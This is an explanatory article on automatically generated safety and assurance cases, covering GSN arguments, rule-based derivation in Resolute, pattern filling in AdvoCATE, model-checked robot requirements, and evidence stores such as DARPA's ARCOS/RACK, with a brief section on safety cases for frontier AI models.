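# Automatically generated safety cases built from engineering and evaluation evidence

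## What a safety case is and what it means to generate one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developers of a railway signalling system, a nuclear plant or an infusion pump write one for the people who decide whether it may operate. An assurance case is the same kind of document for any property, such as security. Writing either by hand takes a lot of work, so since about 2010 researchers have built tools that assemble some or all of the argument from records that engineers already produce, such as design models, test reports, proofs and hazard lists. The results are usually called "automatically generated" safety cases, though the tools differ a good deal in how much of the argument they supply.

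Safety cases grew out of disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which were followed by recommendations that operators argue explicitly for the safety of their systems. Safety cases have since spread to rail, cars, aviation, medical devices and defence. They add an explicit argument to older forms of assurance, so a reader can see the rationale and dispute it. For comparison, DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, but *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) notes that it gives no explicit rationale for its methods.

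Regulators and independent safety auditors read a safety case to decide whether to approve a system. Managers read it before they accept a risk, and developers read it to find the claims that still lack support. Safety cases can be long. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (Denney and Pai, 2022) cites a preliminary case for airport surface surveillance that runs to about 200 pages, and a single slice of a case for an unmanned aircraft that contains over 500 elements.

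### A small argument in GSN

A claim is a statement in the case that can be true or false and needs support. Evidence is a record, such as a test report or a proof, offered in support of a claim. The argument is the chain of claims linking the evidence to the conclusion, with the reasons for thinking that each step holds. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s, is the most common way of drawing a safety case. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), claims appear as goals (rectangles) and references to evidence as solutions (circles). A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a goal follows from the goals beneath it.

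Denney and Pai give a small example about a lithium-polymer battery. The top goal is that failures of the battery system "are acceptably tolerated". The strategy is to argue over each failure mode listed in a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways a part can fail and what happens when it does. The two sub-goals are that the system is free of short circuits and that it acceptably mitigates thermal runaway, a self-heating reaction that can set a battery pack on fire. A short-circuit analysis supports the first. Denney and Pai leave the second open, marked in GSN by a hollow diamond under the box. If engineers then added a test report showing that they had deliberately overheated one cell and its neighbours did not ignite, the argument would appear complete.

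A GSN diagram records what its author asserts, whether or not it is true. The FMEA may not list every failure mode, and a test on one cell may be weak evidence about a full pack in flight. Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the sub-goals give good reason to accept the goal above them but don't prove it. The strategy box adds no support either. It only explains how the argument is organised, and SCSC advises that an author should be able to delete every strategy without affecting the logic of the claims.

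Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the firm Adelard, is the other common notation besides Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rushby finds the two similar apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows, but sees a difference in emphasis. A CAE author would tend to explain at some length in prose why covering a given set of failure modes is enough, while a GSN author would rely on the structure of the diagram to show it.

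Either kind of author can save effort with an argument pattern, a reusable template with empty slots. A pattern for the battery might have the top goal "failures of {system} are acceptably tolerated" and one sub-goal for each {failure mode}, with a mark on the connecting arrow to show that the branch repeats. Filling the slots with data for a motor produces a new argument. According to Rushby, a pattern covers a large part of an argument, which makes it hard to state the assumptions under which it is valid. GSN guidance therefore offers "critical questions" for the author to consider before using a pattern, but filling in the slots automatically does not answer them.

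### Working down and working up

To build the battery argument top-down, the writer starts with the top goal and asks what would convince a reader of it. The standard procedure is a six-step method by Tim Kelly of York. The writer states a goal, defines its terms, chooses a strategy, states what that strategy depends on, and derives sub-goals, then repeats the process for each sub-goal until it is concrete enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. The claim about thermal runaway is therefore written before anyone has run a test, and engineers use it to decide which test to run. If the evidence is never found, or covers less than the claim, SCSC advises weakening the claim until the evidence covers it, then working back up through every claim that depended on it. Writers can be tempted to stretch the evidence instead, and critics often link the habit of starting from "the system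 is safe" to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a conclusion already held.

Bottom-up generation starts by identifying what each of the two reports shows. For example, the analysis shows that one revision of the wiring has no path for a short circuit, and the test shows that one overheated cell did not ignite its neighbours. SCSC calls statements at this level "evidence assertions" because they are about the evidence and not yet about the battery. The two directions differ at the next step, when the author combines these assertions into a higher-level claim. Two reports about two failure modes support the claim that the battery tolerates those two, but not that it tolerates failures in general. Suppose the FMEA also lists overcharging. An author working down from the FMEA would have drawn a third box with nothing beneath it. An author working up has no record about overcharging,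 so they draw no box and see no sign that anything is missing.

To address this problem, SCSC's procedure has the author go back down the structure and check whether the sub-goals are enough. SCSC still says the bottom-up approach will "rarely be used in isolation", because the result normally joins a higher claim that somebody already requires. It recommends working upward when tests and analyses exist but nobody originally planned a safety case, or when an old case needs repair. It also recommends leaving the job to people experienced in GSN, because seeing which records will together support a useful claim takes skill and intuition. A fully bottom-up tool would need some other way to identify those records.

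### Traceability and provenance

In both directions, someone has to know which record bears on which claim. A traceability link is a recorded connection between two artifacts, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. In the battery case, links might run from the cell design to the overheating test and from the test to the sub-goal about thermal runaway. If the supplier changes the cell, an engineer can follow the links and see that the sub-goal needs review. Real projects often lack such links. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on organising engineering around the assurance case, cites earlier findings that engineers check the completeness of evidence and the impact of changes mostly by hand, sometimes with no traceability information.

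Provenance is the record of who or what produced an artifact, when, from which inputs and with which tool. An auditor can use a traceability link to see that the short-circuit analysis concerns the wiring, but needs provenance to see that the analysis used revision B of the wiring when the product now contains revision C. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) describes one system with this focus, the Evidential Tool Bus. It logs the sequence of tool runs behind each result, uses timestamps to find analyses that are out of date with the current design, and reruns only those. AdvoCATE, the toolset that Denney and Pai built at NASA, can store both traceability and provenance information as metadata on the nodes of the argument.

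### Four things called automatic generation

The phrase "automatic generation" covers at least four different activities, and a result about one of them may not carry over to another.

A tool can derive the argument by logical rules. Resolute, built by Gacek and colleagues, takes in a model of the system's architecture, the results of other analyses, and a set of rules for what would justify each claim. For example, a user might write the rule that a program's memory is protected if every program sharing that memory is safe. Resolute then finds those programs in the model and produces a sub-claim for each. The output is a proof, laid out as an assurance case. People write the claims and rules, and Gacek and colleagues say the tool cannot judge whether these are any good, so experts still need to review them.

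Filling a pattern from a system model requires less logic and more bookkeeping. AdvoCATE takes a pattern, a table of system data (hazards, causes, requirements, tests) and a mapping from the table to the pattern's slots, and it produces a finished GSN argument. *Safety Case Patterns*, a NASA paper on the underlying theory, gives a general way to specify the data and a general algorithm for filling the pattern. People design the pattern and make the mapping. In *Safety Case Generation by Model-based Engineering*, Yan, Foster and Habli (2021) object that somebody must revise the mapping whenever a hazard or requirement changes. They describe a variant that avoids this by linking types of slot to types of model element, so that the argument can follow changes in the design. This variant works only for data already in a formal model.

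A tool can also assemble a safety case from an evidence store, a database that holds artifacts, their origin and the links between them in a common data model. RACK, a system from GE Aerospace and Galois, pulls data from requirements tools, code repositories, modelling platforms and build systems into one graph of items and relations. According to Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*, users can query the graph and construct assurance arguments from it. ARCOS is a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification of Software* lists the programme's aims as generating evidence, curating it with its provenance, and automating the construction of the case. People supply the data model, the connection to each source, and the queries or templates that turn stored records into claims. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case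 Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that also relies on people. The tool, illustrated on a remote-control car, builds a case from design artifacts, accumulated evidence and "developer expertise".

Drafting with a language model is the newest of the four. Given a prompt, typically a description of the system and perhaps a pattern or an example, the model writes claims, strategies and sometimes a whole argument. *Trusta* (2023), which pairs language models with formal methods, gives the usual motive: large cases take too much manual work to build and keep current as systems and regulations change. A user can start without writing any rules or data model, but a person then has to check every claim and every reference to evidence, because a fluent claim may not correspond to any record.

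Most tools that start from recorded artifacts work only partly bottom-up. The data flow upward, but a person has already decided the structure of the argument. Resolute starts from a top-level claim that the user has attached to a component and searches downward for rules and facts that would establish it. An AdvoCATE pattern is a top-down argument that someone wrote earlier, with blanks to fill in. A pattern filled from the FMEA would therefore produce the empty box for overcharging that a purely bottom-up method misses. However, the tool can reach only the kinds of conclusion that someone wrote into it, and it will miss any failure mode that is absent from both the template and the data.

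Yan and colleagues found in 2021 that no method automated the whole process across a wide range of systems. Tools tied closely to system models produced only the lower part of a case, because the upper part rests on hazard analyses, which are usually in a form these tools cannot process directly. Pattern filling could produce both parts, but people had to prepare the data by hand.

### Safety cases for frontier AI models

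A safety case for a frontier AI model argues that the model is safe within a particular training or deployment context. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, took its definition from a British defence standard when it set out its plans in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024). By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written versions of the idea into their policies. AISI thought an argument from inability would be enough for the models of that year. Such an argument uses capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to show that the model lacks the capabilities required for a severe harm such as irreversible loss of human control. Evaluations are also the main evidence because there are few alternatives. AISI noted that most frontier developers were not using approaches based on formal proof, and that nobody knew whether such approaches could scale to frontier models.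 That leaves records of behaviour, including results from red teams, who try to break the safety measures. An argument from inability fails once an evaluation shows that a model has the dangerous capabilities, and AISI expected that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument and evidence.

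## Deriving the argument from system models, rules and proofs

Deriving an argument by logical rules gives a firmer guarantee than the other kinds of automatic generation, but it needs more preparation. Engineers must describe the system in a language that a program can interpret exactly, and someone must decide in advance what would justify each claim. A tool can then build the lower part of a safety case, check it, and rebuild it when the design changes.

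### Proof search in Resolute

Gacek and colleagues built Resolute to argue about the security of drones, so its output is an assurance case in the wider sense. Resolute starts from a model in AADL, a standard language for describing the architecture of embedded systems. The model lists the processors, memories and programs, and the connections between them. It describes each component's inputs and outputs but not its code.

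The user then adds claims and rules. A claim is a sentence with a blank in it, such as "the component x only receives messages that pass Decrypt", where Decrypt is the module that decrypts messages from the ground station. A rule gives conditions that are enough to establish a claim. Since the tool can apply one rule to many components, a few rules can produce a large case.

Some conditions need a fact rather than a further claim. For these, the user calls a computation that looks something up in the model or runs an outside tool, such as a scheduling analysis or a model checker. A model checker is a program that tests whether a property holds in every state a model can reach.

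Resolute starts its search from a "prove" statement that the user has attached to a component. It looks for a rule whose conclusion matches this goal and replaces the goal with the rule's conditions. It repeats this for each condition until it has settled them all by computation. Because the model is finite, Resolute can check a condition about "every" component by checking each component in turn. If the search succeeds, Resolute turns the proof into an assurance case by replacing each logical claim with the English sentence the user wrote for it.

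### A drone with three command paths

Suppose a drone's motor controller can receive commands in three ways. Ground-station commands pass through a decryption module that accepts only messages from a known sender. Satellite commands pass through a signature checker and then a router. Commands from a hand-held controller, which a pilot uses during test flights, go straight from its receiver to the motors. The engineers want to claim that the motor controller receives only authenticated commands, and they write two rules:

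```
only_authenticated(m)  if  for every command path p ending at m:
                               authenticated(p)

authenticated(p)       if  for some component k on p:
                               checks_sender(k)  and  unaltered_after(k, p)
```

Under the second rule, a path is authenticated if some component on it checks who sent the message and nothing further along can change the message.

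The tool begins with the goal `only_authenticated(motor controller)` and finds three paths in the model, so it creates three sub-goals. On the ground-station path, the decryption module checks the sender and connects directly to the motors. On the satellite path, the signature checker meets the first condition, but the message then goes through the router. To settle the second condition, the tool runs a separate analysis of the router's code, which finds that the router forwards messages unchanged. The handset path has only one component before the motors, the receiver, and it doesn't check the sender. No other rule applies, so the search stops there:

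```
✗ The motor controller receives only authenticated commands
    ✓ The ground-station path is authenticated
        ✓ The decryption module checks the sender
        ✓ Nothing alters the message afterwards
    ✓ The satellite path is authenticated
        ✓ The signature checker checks the sender
        ✓ Nothing alters the message afterwards (router analysis)
    ✗ The handset path is authenticated
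        ✗ Some component on this path checks the sender
```

The top claim fails because it needs all three branches. The engineers could route the handset through the signature checker or remove the handset path, then run the search again. They could also add a rule that accepts handset commands during test flights. That would turn the cross into a tick without changing the drone, so a reviewer would want to know about it.

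A cross means that Resolute found no justification for the claim, which doesn't show that the claim is false. Gacek and colleagues designed the tool's rules to be sufficient but never complete, and a rule can't use the failure of one claim to support another. An engineer who wants to argue that a violation has occurred must write that as a separate claim with its own rules.

Resolute's own drone example fails in much the same way. In one version of the model, a safety controller can bypass Decrypt and send messages directly. Resolute finds the bypass using the same claims and rules that succeed on the version without it. Very few rules had to change for the real drone's model, which had seven times as many software components as the simplified one. The main exception was the rule that traced each connection back to its source. Data in the real drone could travel in loops, so this rule had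 to be replaced with a more elaborate one that first worked out which components a message could reach before decryption. Writing such rules is close to programming and requires someone who understands both the drone and the search.

### Tables and proofs in AdvoCATE

NASA's AdvoCATE, which fills patterns from a table, depends less on search. For the same drone, part of the table might look like this:

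| Hazard | Cause | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider controls the motors | Forged radio message | Decryption module rejects unknown senders | Proof of the module's code |
| Outsider controls the motors | Unchecked handset | Motors ignore the handset outside test flights | (none yet) |

The pattern might have the top goal "the design acceptably mitigates {hazard}", a branch for each {cause}, a sub-goal that {requirement} holds, and a circle for {evidence}. Filling in the pattern produces one top goal with two branches, the second of which ends in an open goal. Denney and Pai have people write "glue arguments" to join separately generated fragments that don't connect.

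The proof in the first row can come from another program. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes how AdvoCATE calls AutoCert, a tool that analyses source code generated from a system model. AutoCert checks the code against formally stated properties and produces a certificate that another program can check. AdvoCATE then adds the certificate to the argument.

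AdvoCATE also has a pattern for turning an informal claim into a formal one. The user types the formula into a slot, with no restriction on its content. Yan and colleagues point out that this gives experts a lot of freedom but requires them to know the formal language well.

A certificate alone gives little assurance of safety, because the proof shows only that the code matches its specification, and the specification can be wrong. Denney and Pai therefore recommend that a claim about the correctness of a software function include the specification as context, the assumption that the specification is valid, and an explanation of why the function matters to the safety of the whole system. For the decryption module, the specification might be "reject any message without a valid key", and the explanation would have to connect that to the danger of an outsider flying the drone.

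### From a hazard spreadsheet to claims

Many projects record their hazards in a spreadsheet and their design in a modelling tool, and a safety case needs both. *Model-Based Generation of Hazard-Driven Arguments and Formal Verification Evidence for Assurance Cases* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2022) combines them by model transformation, in which a program converts data from one schema to another.

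The demonstration uses an underwater robot. One program reads the hazard spreadsheet row by row and creates a linked record for each hazard, cause, safety requirement, and verification or validation activity. A second program turns each record into a claim, adds a strategy between neighbouring levels of claims, and attaches results as evidence. This has the same effect as filling in an argument pattern, but the pattern is built into the transformation.

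Some claims depend on the design. The robot's safety controller has four modes: operator control, normal automatic operation, high caution and collision avoidance. One requirement is that an operator who asks for control must get it from any mode where they don't already have it. Yan and colleagues put a marker in the spreadsheet instead of writing this as a single claim, and a third program searches the design for every mode the requirement covers. It finds the three automatic modes and creates a claim for each, for example that the high-caution mode has a transition to operator control when the operator requests it. The evidence is that transition, identified by its label in the design.

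If an engineer later adds a fifth mode, the next run creates a claim for that mode. The claim will lack evidence until someone draws the missing transition. A hand-written sentence about "any mode" would stay the same and still appear correct, even with the transition missing.

A fourth program writes a formal assertion, for the model checker FDR, that operator control is reachable. This is weaker than the requirement, since it means only that some sequence of events leads to operator control. The argument depends mostly on the three transition claims. In 2022, users still had to run the assertion in FDR by hand, and the spreadsheet had to use fixed wording so that the program could extract the state names. Yan and colleagues note that searching the design doesn't work for every type of claim.

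### One requirement, from English to evidence

The 2026 work automates more of the steps from a requirement to its evidence. It uses RoboChart, a language for drawing a robot's control software as state machines. A companion tool can translate these into mathematics. One example is a robot that carries mail between eight offices and recharges at a ninth location. The top-level requirement is that the robot delivers the mail, which a flat battery could prevent. The software must therefore keep the probability of running out of power at each office below 0.5, given a starting charge of 20 units and recharging in steps of 4.

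An engineer first enters the requirement into a form in Kapture, a requirements tool. The form has fields for the two battery settings, the event of interest (the robot is at office *x* and its charge is zero), the values of *x* from 1 to 8, and the limit of 0.5. The engineer also adds two traceability links, one to the requirement and one to the safety case claim that the result will support.

A program then converts the form into an assertion for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In PRISM's notation it amounts to:

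```
P < 0.5 [ F (position = x  &  charge = 0) ]     for x = 1, 2, ..., 8
```

The letter F means "at some point in the future". PRISM checks the assertion once for each of the eight offices, using a model with 643,972 states, and all the results are true. Another program reads the report and combines the eight results into one, which is true only if all of them are. It then follows the second link to the claim "PRISM has verified this requirement" and replaces the placeholder beneath it with an evidence node that records the tool, the claim and the result.

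If one office had failed, the program would have created an evidence node with the result "false". A reader would then see a claim that the evidence contradicts, which is more useful than a missing node. But the node wouldn't show why the office failed, so the engineer would have to open the model checker and look for the sequence of events that caused the failure.

The chain from requirement to evidence is complete in this example, but the requirement is weak. A robot that always runs out of power eventually, equally often at each of the eight offices, would pass, because its probability of doing so at any one office is 1/8, well below 0.5. A second requirement, that the robot should average more than eight moves before running out of power, doesn't exclude this robot either. A third requires only that there is some path on which the robot never gets stuck. The case study is meant to demonstrate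 the tools, and nobody is proposing to approve a robot on these grounds. Still, marking all three requirements as met under "the robot shall deliver the mail" would be much more reassuring than it should be.

Yan and colleagues tested the workflow on four robots with 12 assertions in total. Where earlier researchers had written assertions by hand for the same models, the generated ones gave the same verdicts. The models were small, with 5 to 25 states in the original diagrams.

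The generation steps took less than a second for each robot. An engineer estimated that filling in the form took 5 to 10 minutes per requirement, and that it saved 3 to 10 minutes on writing an assertion and 1 to 2 minutes on updating the case. By these estimates, the first pass saves little time, if any. The stronger benefits are that engineers don't need to learn the model checkers' languages and later runs replace old evidence without anyone editing the case.

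### When an artifact changes

A tool can use traceability links to work out which claims a change affects. If the drone's router gets new software, the claim that nothing alters satellite messages becomes uncertain, and so does the top claim. If a new analysis finds that the router can rewrite messages, the lower claim is invalid and the top claim loses one of its three supports. The claim about the ground-station path is unaffected, so nobody needs to repeat the work behind it.

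Existing tools automate different parts of this process. *ACCESS* describes a prototype called ACME, which stores the location of each artifact and a small test to run on it. When the user asks for an evaluation, ACME runs the tests and marks the artifacts that fail. It can also translate the whole case into the language of Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to look for errors in the argument's logic. People still have to repair the design or the argument when ACME finds a problem.

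Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, regenerate part of the argument. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and slows down or stops when radiation rises. Whenever an engineer saves the file of the robot's required properties, a plugin runs PRISM, reads the results and writes a new argument that AdvoCATE can open. The argument has a top goal, a strategy, and one sub-goal per property, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as evidence. Because changes to the property file trigger the plugin, an engineer who edits only the robot's model would need another way to start it.

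Regenerating the diagram doesn't always show whether the robot is safe. For eleven of the seventeen properties, PRISM calculates a number, such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone, with no limit set on it. The plugin can attach the number to a sub-goal, but someone has to decide whether it is low enough, and decide again if it changes.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also plan a fuller process for changes after deployment. A tool would follow the links from a changed artifact, sort the affected goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use a cost tag on each goal to help decide what to redo first. It would automatically rerun checks that need few resources and leave resource-intensive or high-stakes ones to people. So far they have built only the design stage. They link the FDR results by hand, as they do the cost tags, which they add after generating the argument, and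 they list automated analysis of changes as future work.

Some systems change their own configuration while running, so some of their evidence can't be produced in advance. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to build a partial case before deployment and complete it automatically during operation. In one example, an underwater vehicle adjusts its speed and switches sensors on or off when a sensor degrades. Each new configuration must be checked against limits on accuracy and energy use. If the software can't find a suitable one within two seconds, the vehicle must stop. Calinescu and colleagues assume the underlying vehicle and its requirements are correct, and leave the argument for both to other methods.

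### What a derivation guarantees

A successful derivation shows only that the conclusion is true if the rules are sound, the facts in the model are true and the tools work properly. Gacek and colleagues state that their cases are valid only "with respect to the user specified claims and rules".

The model may not match the real system. If the engineers had left out the handset path, the tool would have found two authenticated paths and approved the drone. It would also approve a model with no command paths at all, because any statement about every member of an empty set is true. One rule in Resolute accepts that a program's memory is protected if the model lists its operating system as seL4, a kernel designed for security. The rule only compares a label with a piece of text, so it doesn't check whether the actual drone has that kernel or whether the kernel is configured correctly. *ACCESS*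 states that proving properties of a formal model is never enough for assurance. Someone also has to argue, with evidence, that the model corresponds to the actual hardware and software.

The rules may also mean less than their English wording suggests. Another of the York robots searches for dangerous gas and must raise a flag when it finds some. In the formal version, the flag must come before any other event except a repeat of the gas signal. The check compares only the sequences of events that can happen, so a robot that froze after finding gas would pass. A reader who saw only that result might think the tool had shown that the robot always raises its flag. A separate requirement, that the software never deadlocks, would catch the freeze.

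Yan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such a translation correct, because the structured English had no exact meaning until they gave it one. They rely instead on established patterns from earlier research and on testing. This is reasonable, but someone still has to judge whether the formula matches what the engineer intended.

All this supports an objection to derived safety cases in general: formal notation can make weak premises look strong. A reviewer sees a long chain of ticks, knows that a computer checked every step, and pays less attention to where the chain starts. The nuclear robot provides an example. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers caution mode. The formula they give is:

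```
P >= 1 [ F (radiation = warning  &  mode = caution) ]
```

This formula requires only that, at some point, radiation is at the warning level while the robot is in caution mode. It would be satisfied by a robot that ignored ten warnings and responded to the eleventh, but not by one that worked perfectly and never encountered radiation. Running the model checker again wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the checker tests the formula and is not given the description.

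Hand-written cases also have weak premises, and those premises are harder to find. The mismatch in the radiation property is visible because the exact formula appears next to the description. If an engineer had written "testing confirms that the robot responds to warnings", a reviewer would have had much less detail to check. Rules also reduce the amount of reasoning to review, because an expert who finds a fault in one Resolute rule has found it in every branch where the tool used that rule.

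I think this reply is right about cases whose readers can see and understand the premises, but the tools don't always make that easy. GSN has separate boxes for context and assumptions. Resolute had neither in 2014, though Gacek and colleagues said that text fields would be simple to add. Computations don't automatically appear in the finished case either. A reader of the seL4 example could therefore see a tick beside "the memory of this program is protected" with no sign that the claim depends on a label. Inside Resolute, the user can click through to the rule. An outside reviewer who receives only the exported case can't, and would need to ask for the rules and the model as well.

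## Demonstrations that assemble cases from stores of engineering evidence

Rule-based derivation needs a formal model of the design, but most of the evidence about a real aircraft is in requirements databases, test logs, code repositories and Word documents. Each supplier also has its own tools and formats. To build a case from this material, a tool first has to gather it in one place and link related records. ARCOS, the DARPA programme behind RACK, tried to do this for military software.

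### What ARCOS set out to do

The US Department of Defense defines certification as the process of determining that a system's risk is acceptable. According to *ARCOS*, DARPA's public summary of the programme, certification can't keep up with the amount of new software for two reasons. First, human evaluators face more evidence than they can absorb, so their evaluations may be superficial, incomplete or very slow. They also have biases and must interpret vaguely worded requirements, so results vary between evaluations. Second, nobody has a principled way to combine evaluations, so if ten aircraft use the same navigation component, evaluators have to examine it ten times.

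GE Research (2022) said that re-certifying modest code changes can take a year and cost $5 million. GE was leading a $10.5 million ARCOS project at the time, so it had a reason to pick a striking figure.

When DARPA (2019) announced the programme, it wanted tools that would automatically assess software evidence and justify the result in a way people could understand. This goal is more ambitious than automating the paperwork, because the tools would also do part of the evaluator's job.

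DARPA split the work into three stages. Three teams built tools to generate evidence for both new and existing software. One team, led by GE, built the store that organises the evidence, checks its quality and keeps its provenance. Three more teams built tools to construct and assess assurance cases. In a simple example, a tool from the first group tests whether a drone returns home when its battery runs low. The store links the result to the requirement, the software version and the test tool. A case-building tool then places the result under a claim about low batteries, and an assessment tool looks for claims that are still unsupported.

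The programme's public end product is a website, which Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* describes as a home for the simulators, verification tools and data that came out of ARCOS. There appear to be no public final measurements, such as hours saved per certification or errors found, and no public evaluation by certifiers. Almost all the public evidence about ARCOS therefore comes from the teams that built the tools.

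### How RACK stores evidence

RACK (the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit) gives every team the same data model, which defines the kinds of item the store can hold, such as systems, hazards, requirements, tests and test results, and the relations allowed between them. A requirement governs a system, a test verifies a requirement, and a result confirms a test. RACK stores each fact as a triple, such as "test T1 verifies requirement R1". The triples form a graph that a query can follow from a hazard to a single test run.

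A team can add its own subtypes, such as a particular kind of software requirement, and a general query about requirements will still find them. A committee with one member from each team met every two weeks to agree on changes to the model.

To load the output of a new tool, somebody writes a short script that extracts the requirements or results from the original files into spreadsheets. A template then turns each row into items and links. RACK rejects rows with badly formatted dates, and the standard templates also reject links to items that aren't in the store. So if a test file links T7 to requirement R12 and nobody has loaded R12, the error shows up immediately. Once all the data is loaded, RACK runs wider checks, such as searching for requirements without descriptions.

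The same requirement may also appear under different names, such as "SRS-Req1" in one file and "SRS_Req1" in another. A matching tool scores likely pairs, but a person decides whether to merge them, because names as similar as "SRS_Req1" and "SRS_Req2" probably refer to different requirements. RACK merges records in a separate copy of the data, so a reviewer can still trace a merged record back to its source.

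The store can load 2.5 million triples in under 15 minutes, including the checks on each row. This counts only machine time, not the work of writing the scripts and agreeing on the model.

### A query for requirements without a passing test

RACK comes with more than 30 ready-made queries. One finds every requirement without a passing test. In words, it amounts to this:

```
List every requirement R in the store, except those where
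    some test T verifies R,  and
    some result of T has the status "Passed".
```

Suppose the store holds these records about a drone:

| Requirement | Test | Software version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: return home on low battery | T1 | 1.0 | Passed |
| R1: return home on low battery | T1 | 1.1 | Failed |
| R2: land after losing GPS | T2 | 1.1 | Passed |
| R3: stay inside the permitted area | T3 | 1.1 | Failed |
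| R4: return home after losing the radio link | none | | |

The query returns R3, whose only test failed, and R4, which has no test. It leaves out R1 because T1 passed once, on version 1.0, even though the drone now runs version 1.1, which fails T1. To catch this, the engineer has to change the query to require a passing result from the current version. The query then returns R1, R3 and R4. This works only because the store recorded which version each test ran on.

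A person could find these gaps by reading five rows, but it would take far longer with thousands of requirements in several layers, where one requirement exists to satisfy another. A query can follow all the layers at once, which is the clearest advantage of an evidence store. The store also closes part of the gap in the battery example. R4 has no evidence at all, but the query still finds it because somebody recorded the requirement.

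Hazards that nobody recorded, such as ice on the propellers, still do not appear. RACK's reports can mark a search for bad records as successful when it finds none. This is reasonable for checking data, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding about the drone.

Queries of this kind suit standards that require particular records. *Automated DO-178C Compliance Summary through Evidence Curation* (Paul, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) uses curated evidence to compile a summary of compliance with the aircraft software guidelines. Much of that job is checking that the right artifacts exist and are connected to each other, which a database does well.

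A tool can also query the finished case. Castillo-Effen (2024), in *Assurance Cases as Knowledge Graphs*, describes work at Lockheed Martin on cases that programs can read, partly to prevent "assurance rot", his term for a case going out of date as the system changes. In his small example, the top claim, "The system is secure", has two sub-claims: that the system uses strong encryption, and that it has passed all its security tests. Only the second has evidence. A query that checks whether every sub-claim has evidence returns "false", and another returns the identifier of the encryption claim.

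If someone then attached any record to the encryption claim, the first query would return "true", because it counts pieces of evidence without checking their content. Even good evidence for both sub-claims would leave the top claim in doubt, because someone can still steal a password to a system with strong encryption. Castillo-Effen accepts this and treats the argument as a suggestion that a claim holds, which people then weigh against the risks and benefits of using the system.

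### DesCert and the evidence for a drone's failsafe

In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) worked on the first stage of ARCOS, so their tools produce evidence for a safety case that others would assemble. The team came from SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington. They tested the tools on the Advanced Fail Safe module of ArduCopter, an open-source drone platform. The module detects and responds to certain failures, including low battery, loss of GPS or communications, and flight outside the permitted area.

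An engineer first writes each requirement in CLEAR, a restricted form of English that a program can interpret. The Text2Test tool turns the requirements into test inputs and rules for judging whether the software's output is right. It also helps generate a model of the requirements, and the model checker Sally checks this model for specific properties. Other tools examine the code, including one that labels numbers with terms such as "ground speed" and "air speed" and reports an error if a programmer mixes them up. An ordinary type checker would miss this error because both are numbers. A workflow tool reruns the analyses and tracks the results as the design changes, and the team loads the evidence into RACK.

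Text2Test works from the requirements, so a failed test means the software violates a requirement. Daikon, another tool in the suite, works from the software and suggests properties that appear to hold. If a programmer mistakenly set the low-battery threshold too low, Daikon could report that threshold as a property of the program. Someone would have to compare it with the intended threshold before using it as evidence of safety.

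People also identify the hazards and turn them into requirements as input for the tools. Shankar and colleagues say that requirements should begin with a list of hazards and an argument that the list is exhaustive.

Shankar and colleagues call a safety case efficient if a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws by looking at individual steps, without having to test the whole system. They argue that reusable tools help because a claim such as "this type checker catches all errors of this kind" can be refuted by a failure in any project that uses the tool. A reviewer of one drone therefore benefits from other projects' experience with it. The argument is plausible, but running the tools on ArduCopter shows only that they can produce the evidence. A study with reviewers would be needed to find out whether the evidence helps them spot more flaws.

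### CLARISSA and reusable arguments

*CLARISSA*, by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, addresses a later stage and builds a case for the same drone platform. Its toolset connects ASCE, a commercial safety case editor, to a logic engine called s(CASP). The top claim is that the ArduCopter software is fit for purpose, which here means surveillance flights inside a fixed boundary. Three branches support this claim: the requirements capture what the drone should do, the software meets the requirements, and the software has no unacceptable effects.

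Much of the automation comes from "theories", which are argument patterns with their own justification and a list of the evidence they need. The ArduCopter case uses four. One covers static analysis, the examination of code without running it. Its top claim is roughly that tool T shows that code C has property P in environment E. An expert places the theory in the case and specifies T, C, P and E. ASCE then generates the sub-claims, checks that each entry is of the right type and adds a set of standard doubts for the author to answer. For ArduCopter, T was the Checker Framework, from the DesCert tool suite.

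ASCE can also report claims without arguments, missing evidence and unanswered doubts. It then converts the case into a logic program so that s(CASP) can check for semantic problems, such as contradictions between parts of the case. Users can add their own rules, such as one requiring a code coverage report with all test results.

One of the suggested rules, on completeness, requires every declared combination of object, property and environment to appear at least once in the case. It would catch the omission if "strong wind" were declared as an environment and never mentioned again. However, the rule can't detect missing declarations, so a case in which strong wind was never declared would still count as complete.

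People still write the theories, choose where to apply them, put the claims into a form the engine can process, and argue for the steps between theories. They also make the final judgement, since the project's method counts an argument as sound only when human evaluators attest that the evidence is strong enough, the reasoning is justified and the remaining risks are negligible.

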